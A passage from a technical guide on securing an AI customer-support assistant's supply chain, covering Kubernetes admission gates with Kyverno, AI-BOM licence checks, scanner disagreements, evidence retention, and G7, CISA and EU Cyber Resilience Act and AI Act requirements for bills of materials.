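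  4. every file in M has a completed scan less than 7 days old
  5. no scan of M has an open finding of level "error"
  6. the attack test covers M itself, not an earlier version
If M fails a line, or the gate cannot check it,
refuse M and report the line.
```

The last sentence keeps a failed scan from counting as a clean one.

Many companies run their containers on Kubernetes, software that starts and supervises containers across a group of machines called a cluster. A natural place for the gate is admission, when the cluster accepts or rejects a request to start something. Kyverno is a widely used open-source tool for admission rules. Nirmata created it and in 2020 gave it to CNCF, the foundation that also hosts Kubernetes, according to CNCF's *Extending Kubernetes policy enforcement to runtime security for AI workloads* (2026).

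A gate can also parse evidence without using its contents. The sample policy in Kyverno's *Verify CycloneDX SBOM (Keyless)* checks that a container image has a CycloneDX file with the expected signer, which covers part of line 1. A file that listed a forbidden licence would pass, because the policy does not check licences.

### A signed model refused for its licence

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the next version of the assistant from a different base model licensed under GPL-3.0-only. The release workflow signs the result as usual. The model passes line 1, but the gate rejects it at line 2.

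*AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) presents a working example of this case, built with Kyverno. The model's weights ship as a container image, which the cluster accepts only if it comes from one internal registry, is referenced by digest and carries the operator's signature. A second set of rules verifies the signature on the model's CycloneDX AI-BOM, then checks the licence it declares. The cluster refused a model with a valid signature from the trusted key because its AI-BOM declared GPL-3.0-only and the site allows only Apache-2.0 and MIT.

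The test tries to start seven workloads on every change and every day. One should pass, and each of the other six breaks a particular rule, such as having no signature, a signature from an unknown signer, or no AI-BOM. In the October run, the cluster admitted the valid workload and refused each of the others under the rule it broke. The design is good because a gate that refused everything, or refused workloads for the wrong reason, would fail the test.

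It is still one practitioner's test on a purpose-built system, and the published rule has gaps that a company should close before copying it:

- The rule passes if at least one model in the AI-BOM has at least one allowed licence. An AI-BOM that listed an MIT model and a GPL model would therefore pass.
- It looks for the model in the main list of components. The support company's AI-BOM describes the assistant under `metadata` instead, which CycloneDX also permits, so the gate would refuse it whatever its licence.
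- The same key signs the model and the AI-BOM. If the operator copies the wrong licence from a model hub and signs the AI-BOM, the gate will believe it.

The third gap matters most, since licence data is often poor. Erfan and colleagues found no licence in about 27% of the generated AI-BOMs they studied, and a strict gate would refuse all of those models. For ordinary packages, Wang and colleagues tested the generators on 100 Python projects they had examined by hand, and the generators got the licences right less than 20% of the time. A refusal is therefore a reason to read the actual licence. If a lawyer approves an exception, the company should record it for that one digest, with an end date, and leave the AI-BOM unchanged.

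The gate's own settings can also make it ineffective. Kyverno can run a rule in a mode that records violations without blocking them, which is useful during a trial but easy to forget afterwards. ControlPlane and CNCF's *Kyverno End User Threat Model Report 2026* (2026) recommends controlling this mode and adding a second enforcement layer that does not depend on Kyverno. The company must also decide what happens when the gate is down. An attacker can bypass the checks by crashing the gate if the cluster then admits everything, but a fault in the gate can stop the assistant from restarting if the cluster refuses everything.

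### A new finding against a model in service

Now suppose the assistant has been running for a month when the model scanner's maker adds a detection rule. That night's scan reports an "error" in a small file from the base model's folder, with digest 6e0d. Staff can follow the evidence as follows:

1. They search the inventory for 6e0d and find it only in base model b40a.
2. They check the signed list of files for the assistant, 7c1e. The file is not on it, so the production server never loaded it.
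3. They look up which models came from b40a. The provenance record shows that the training machine had the base model's folder when it produced 7c1e. If it loaded the file, harmful code could have altered the new weights or stolen credentials.
4. They keep the assistant running but send all refunds to a person for approval, while somebody inspects the file.

With only the second step and no provenance record, staff could reasonably but mistakenly have closed the finding because the file was not in production.

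The alarm may well be false, as most were in Ali and Case's test on Hugging Face models. If the file is harmless, staff sign a decision that records its digest, the finding and the reason, so that later scans do not start the same investigation. If it is malicious, they replace the training machine's credentials, remove b40a from the list of approved inputs and train again from a clean copy. They can also use the digest in the refund log to list every refund that 7c1e issued.

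An admission gate acts only when something starts, so it will not remove the running assistant. But if b40a leaves the approved list on Monday and the assistant crashes on Wednesday night, line 3 will block the restart. The company should therefore have an approved replacement ready before it withdraws an input.

The pipeline also needs a way to find models that never passed the gate. Google Cloud describes k8s-aibom, a program that watches a Kubernetes cluster for AI workloads and writes a CycloneDX 1.6 AI-BOM for each one it finds. It recognises workloads by patterns in container images, settings and commands, so it would probably find a common model server such as vLLM but could miss a custom one.

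### Where to keep the evidence, and for how long

*You Built and Signed Your SBOM. Now What?* (Bisi, 2026) recommends storing the SBOM in two places. One copy stays in the container registry, attached to the image's digest, where a deployment gate can find it. Another goes into a searchable inventory such as Dependency-Track, where staff can look up which products contain a given component. The support company needs a third place for files that fit neither, such as the attack tester's full report.

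Copying an image to another registry may leave the attached evidence behind, and the gate at the destination will then reject the image. Mikhalev avoided this by moving the images and all their signatures into an isolated cluster as a single signed file. The company should keep each model's evidence for at least as long as any descendant of that model is in use, since somebody may discover a poisoned dataset years after the training run.

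Most evidence also goes out of date, but for different reasons:

| Evidence | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|
| Signature | Someone steals the key, or the signer withdraws the claim |
| Provenance record | Nothing, although an input may later turn out to be bad |
| Model or library scan | The scanner gains new rules, or its database gains new flaws |
| VEX statement | The company builds a new image or starts using the faulty code |
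| Attack test | The model, its instructions, its tools or its filter change, or new attacks appear |

It is better for the company to give scans a maximum age and to tie attack tests to the digests of everything they covered, including the instructions and the filter's settings. A single expiry date for all evidence would force the company to renew signatures for no reason and let it rely on an attack test after the instructions had changed.

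A scanner can re-check a stored bill of materials without the original image, but the results can differ from those of scanning the image directly. Churakova and colleagues compared each tool's direct scan of an image with its scan of a bill of materials that the same tool had generated, and the best match was 86.7%. The company could scan its stored bills every day and the images every week.

### When two tools disagree

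Before deciding which of two conflicting tools is right, staff should check that both examined the same digest and used the same type of identifier. They should then compare the tools' databases, since Churakova and colleagues found that database differences had the largest effect. Often one scanner has newer or broader data.

The store should keep each verdict as a separate record with its tool, version and date. The gate can then apply a stated rule, such as "refuse if either scanner reports an error", and the company can change the rule later without scanning everything again. A single combined label, like the one on Hugging Face's hub, would not allow this. A person's decision can override a scanner's finding, but only for the digest and finding that person reviewed.

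All this takes little machine time. In the study of Docker Hub images, running six scanners on one image took a median of 117 seconds. A few very slow images raised the mean to 197 seconds, which is the better figure for estimating total time. At that rate, a company with 20 images would need about 66 minutes for a full round of scanning.

Failed scans are a larger concern. In the same study, Trivy completed 79.9% of its scans, compared with at least 94.6% for each of the other five tools. Most of its error messages came from waiting for access to a shared local cache, so a company that runs one scan at a time may have fewer failures. The gate still has to detect failed scans, so line 4 requires a completed scan.

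Staff time is the main expense, and adding a scanner increases it. If Trivy and Grype together report 1,000 findings and share 69% of them, about 310 findings come from only one scanner. Checking those at five minutes each would take about 26 hours. The company could limit this work by first checking the findings that would block a release, and by using its VEX statements to close findings in code that the assistant never runs.

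## Who asks for this evidence, and in what form?

The support company collects this evidence for its own decisions, but customers and regulators may ask for it too. Governments have mostly recommended what the evidence should contain. EU law, however, requires a bill of materials for many products but does not specify the format.

### The G7's list for AI systems

On 12 May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries published minimum elements for an AI-BOM, which they call an "SBOM for AI". The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) built on an outline from the previous year, BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The list has 50 elements in seven clusters:

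| Cluster | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata about the file itself | 10 | Author, signature, tool that generated it |
| The whole system | 9 | Components, data flow, intended application |
| Models | 13 | Identifier, digest, licence |
| Datasets | 10 | Provenance, digest, sensitivity |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system, link to a list of hardware |
| Security | 4 | Controls, certifications, link to known vulnerabilities |
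| Performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics such as robustness, operating figures such as uptime |

These elements add to those of an ordinary SBOM, so the company would still have to list its software libraries. The added elements are expressly "not mandatory". On its page *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency ANSSI says it expects the document to change as AI develops.

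The "system data flow" element may be the most useful one for the support company. Nathanson and colleagues had objected that an AI-BOM lists a system's parts but not how they combine to create a vulnerability. The company could use this element to record that text from tickets reaches the model and that the model can call the refund tool. A reviewer could then see that a ticket might trigger a refund.

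The working group also considered an element for how much a system decides on its own, but left it out, noting that countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety requirements. The assistant's AI-BOM could therefore include every element on the list without showing whether a refund needs a person's approval.

### CISA's list for all software

On 29 July, CISA and 17 partner agencies replaced the minimum elements for ordinary SBOMs that the US government had published in 2021. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) makes these main changes:

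| Subject | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data fields | 7 | 17, with additions such as the digest, the licence and the author's signature |
| Components | Top-level dependencies only | All components, including the dependencies of dependencies |
| Missing information | One category, "known unknowns" | The author states whether a fact is unknown or withheld |
| Formats | SPDX, CycloneDX and SWID tags | SPDX and CycloneDX |

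CISA seems too optimistic about the accuracy of SBOMs. It says that SBOM data has improved so much since 2021 that recipients can expect it to be accurate, and that if an SBOM doesn't list a component, the recipient should be able to conclude that a new flaw in that component does not affect them. But the generators that Wang and colleagues tested rarely listed the same packages for a given project, so a recipient should not rule out a serious flaw based on one SBOM.

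CISA's document adds no fields for AI. It applies the general elements to AI as it does to other software, mentions that model cards may hold other useful information, and refers readers to the G7 list. All 17 of CISA's fields have counterparts in the G7 list, ten under metadata and seven under models. A company that describes its model as carefully as any other component has therefore covered about a third of the G7 list.

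The G7 list adds much more for datasets. CISA lets an SBOM omit files that are not code, so the support tickets need not appear.

### What EU law requires

Both lists are voluntary, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is binding. It covers hardware and software products sold in the EU, so it would probably apply if the support company sold its assistant for customers to run on their own servers. The company would then have to produce an SBOM covering at least the top-level dependencies. It could choose whether to share the SBOM with customers, but a regulator could request the document when checking compliance.

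This minimum is lower than CISA's. An SBOM that lists only top-level dependencies could omit the GPU library with the faulty image decoder, which was in the assistant's container only because another package required it. The act's definition of an SBOM does not mention models or datasets. Weights that ship with the product would plausibly count as a component, but the tickets used to train them probably would not.

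Other parts of the act give the company reasons to keep evidence beyond the SBOM. Makers must exercise due diligence on the third-party components they use, including free open-source ones, and a scan report on the base model would help to show that the company did so. Makers also may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. If the company releases the assistant with a flawed library that the assistant never calls, a VEX statement backed by evidence would help to explain that decision.

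The reporting duties already apply. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) notes that they include products already on the market. A maker that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must notify a national incident-response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single platform. Suppose the company learns at 9:00 on a Monday that an attacker has exploited a flaw in the assistant:

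1. By 9:00 on Tuesday, it must send an early warning.
2. By 9:00 on Thursday, it must describe the flaw and the attack in general terms, along with any measures that it has taken or that users can take.
3. Within 14 days of a fix or other mitigation becoming available, it must send a final report.

Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, and a final report is due a month after the second notification. The company must also tell affected users, in a machine-readable format where appropriate.

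The act defines a vulnerability as any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. That seems broad enough to include prompt injection, in which case a single fraudulent refund could start the 24-hour clock. The company would need logs that let staff quickly work out what happened.

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A customer-support assistant would probably not count as high-risk. According to *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo from the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, the Act requires technical documentation covering the system's architecture, software components, training methods, datasets, data provenance and tests. An AI-BOM could supply part of this, but the Act does not require one.

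Article 15 of the AI Act sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If the Cyber Resilience Act covers the same product, its maker can satisfy the cybersecurity requirement by meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and showing in the declaration of conformity that the product has the necessary level of protection. The maker must still meet the accuracy and robustness requirements separately.

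The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The table lists the new dates, taken from Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026), and the dates for the Cyber Resilience Act.

| Date | What starts to apply |
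|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, including the SBOM |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk systems embedded in products |

### Does the law name a format?

The Cyber Resilience Act requires only a "commonly used and machine-readable format", so SPDX and CycloneDX should both qualify. The act lets the European Commission specify a format and a list of elements, but the Commission had apparently not done so by early December 2026.

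Harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request, may add detail. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, a maker who follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Makers who choose another route must describe their own solution in the product's technical documentation.

Most of these standards are unfinished. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reported in August that the standards body ETSI had begun the approval process for 17 of them. The first European standard to support the act came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

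The draft that deals with SBOMs is prEN 40000-1-3, on vulnerability handling. Its scope, as given in StandICT.eu's *CRA SR M/606 PT3 Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements*, repeats the act's wording about a commonly used format but does not name one. The public enquiry closed in March 2026, according to CEN's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025). The company should check whether a final version has appeared before it designs its SBOM around the draft.

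### Should buyers demand AI-BOMs now?

Friedman and Leiserson describe two routes to wider use of AI-BOMs. On the supply side, model developers, toolmakers, customers and governments would agree on a short list of fields. On the demand side, buyers and regulators would require suppliers to know what is in their AI systems, at first without prescribing a document. The payment-card industry's security standard already does something similar for software, requiring an inventory of components without dictating its structure.

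Friedman and Leiserson recommend using both routes together. The work on fields could have little practical use without demand, but if the fields aren't agreed, each customer might ask for a different document, and suppliers would probably resist. Their model legislation gives an official 540 days to publish minimum elements for an AI-BOM and up to another 180 days to put them into procurement rules, for a total of up to about two years.

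Their model contract clause could apply sooner. It requires a supplier to keep an inventory of the software, models, datasets, tools and services in its AI system, detailed enough to assess quickly whether a new flaw affects the system. The support company's linked records would meet much of this requirement. The Cyber Resilience Act gives public buyers in the EU further leverage by requiring member states to ensure that procurement takes compliance with the Act's security requirements into account.

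One objection to demanding AI-BOMs now is that different companies would fill in the same fields differently. Friedman and Leiserson themselves make this criticism of the G7 list, and single out "security controls" and "model input-output properties" as open-ended. The criticism is fair, because under "security controls" one supplier could write "input filter" and another could give the filter's version, threshold and test results.

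Even the model's digest is ambiguous, because the G7 list suggests a digest of the weights, the model file or other related artifacts. One supplier could give the digest of the weights file and another the root digest of the whole folder.

Friedman and Leiserson also argue that the G7 list can hardly serve as a baseline because it is not mandatory. This argument is less convincing because CISA's list creates no new requirements either. A buyer can write either list into a contract, and precise definitions would matter more than a list's legal status.

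They address vagueness by starting with facts that suppliers can record fairly consistently, such as names, versions, digests, licences and direct suppliers. The SPDX working group also chose a short list. But their model legislation tells the official to consider fields including a dataset's country of origin and processing history, which the memo elsewhere describes as hard to standardise.

Even with agreed fields, a file's contents could be false. Friedman and Leiserson argue that bills of materials suit contracts because a buyer can easily check that one exists and is well formed. But a well-formed file can leave out much of the product, so the contract should also let the buyer compare a sample of entries with the delivered files.

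Another objection is that suppliers will refuse to disclose the most useful facts. Friedman and Leiserson accept that many developers of the largest commercial models treat training data and lineage as trade secrets. They reply that an AI-BOM should record each gap, and that visible gaps and pressure from buyers may together lead suppliers to disclose more. CISA's distinction between unknown and withheld facts would help buyers apply this pressure, because they could see which suppliers had chosen not to answer.

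Even with an explicit gap, the support company would not know whether its base model had been trained on a website later reported as poisoned. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that buyers can instead ask specific questions, or accept a certificate or an outside assessment. The company could ask the publisher whether it had used that website, without requesting the full list of sources. The company would have to trust the answer, but a signed answer would at least make the publisher accountable for it.

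Experience with ordinary SBOMs gives some support to the demand route. In an ENISA survey from the end of 2025, 78% of respondents had begun to implement SBOMs and 44% were in a pilot or limited phase, according to Digital Watch's *ENISA finds Cyber Resilience Act driving SBOM adoption across industries*. ENISA credits the Cyber Resilience Act with speeding up investment. But organisations that answer a survey about SBOMs may be unusually interested in them, and the figures do not measure the quality of the files. Friedman also has a stake in the comparison, since he led the US government's work on SBOMs and now advises companies on related practices.

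### How the documents reach buyers

A supplier can ship an SBOM with the product, post each version's SBOM at its own web address, or offer it through a database. A customer with 50 suppliers may have to learn 50 arrangements and recheck each one after every release.

The Transparency Exchange API (TEA) is meant to replace these with a single method. OWASP and Ecma International are developing it, and the Ecma International charter for the project calls for an interface that works with any format. Slides from FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, describe the main parts. For the support company, they would work roughly like this:

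1. The company publishes its AI-BOM, VEX statements and attestations for each release on a TEA server.
2. The customer's software uses an identifier for the assistant to find that server.
3. It downloads the documents that the customer may see, and later learns of new versions or the end of support.

A further feature, called insights, would let customers ask questions, such as whether any product they license contains a certain library, instead of downloading whole files. The supplier could answer without revealing its full list of components, which may ease some objections to disclosure. Customers also wouldn't have to convert between SPDX and CycloneDX.

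The accuracy of such an answer depends on the supplier's inventory. If the inventory generator missed the library, the server would wrongly return "no", and the customer would have no file to check with another tool.

TEA is not yet a finished standard. Its first beta came out in May 2025, and its expected submission date slipped from December 2025 to June 2026, according to minutes from the Apache Software Foundation. TEA was not among the five documents that Ecma International (2026) approved on 30 June. Developers can already experiment with it using the client in *dotnet tea*, which supports a later beta and has been tested against a public server. The support company could run a trial with a willing customer, but for now its contracts should rely on something simpler, such as signed files at a fixed address for each release.
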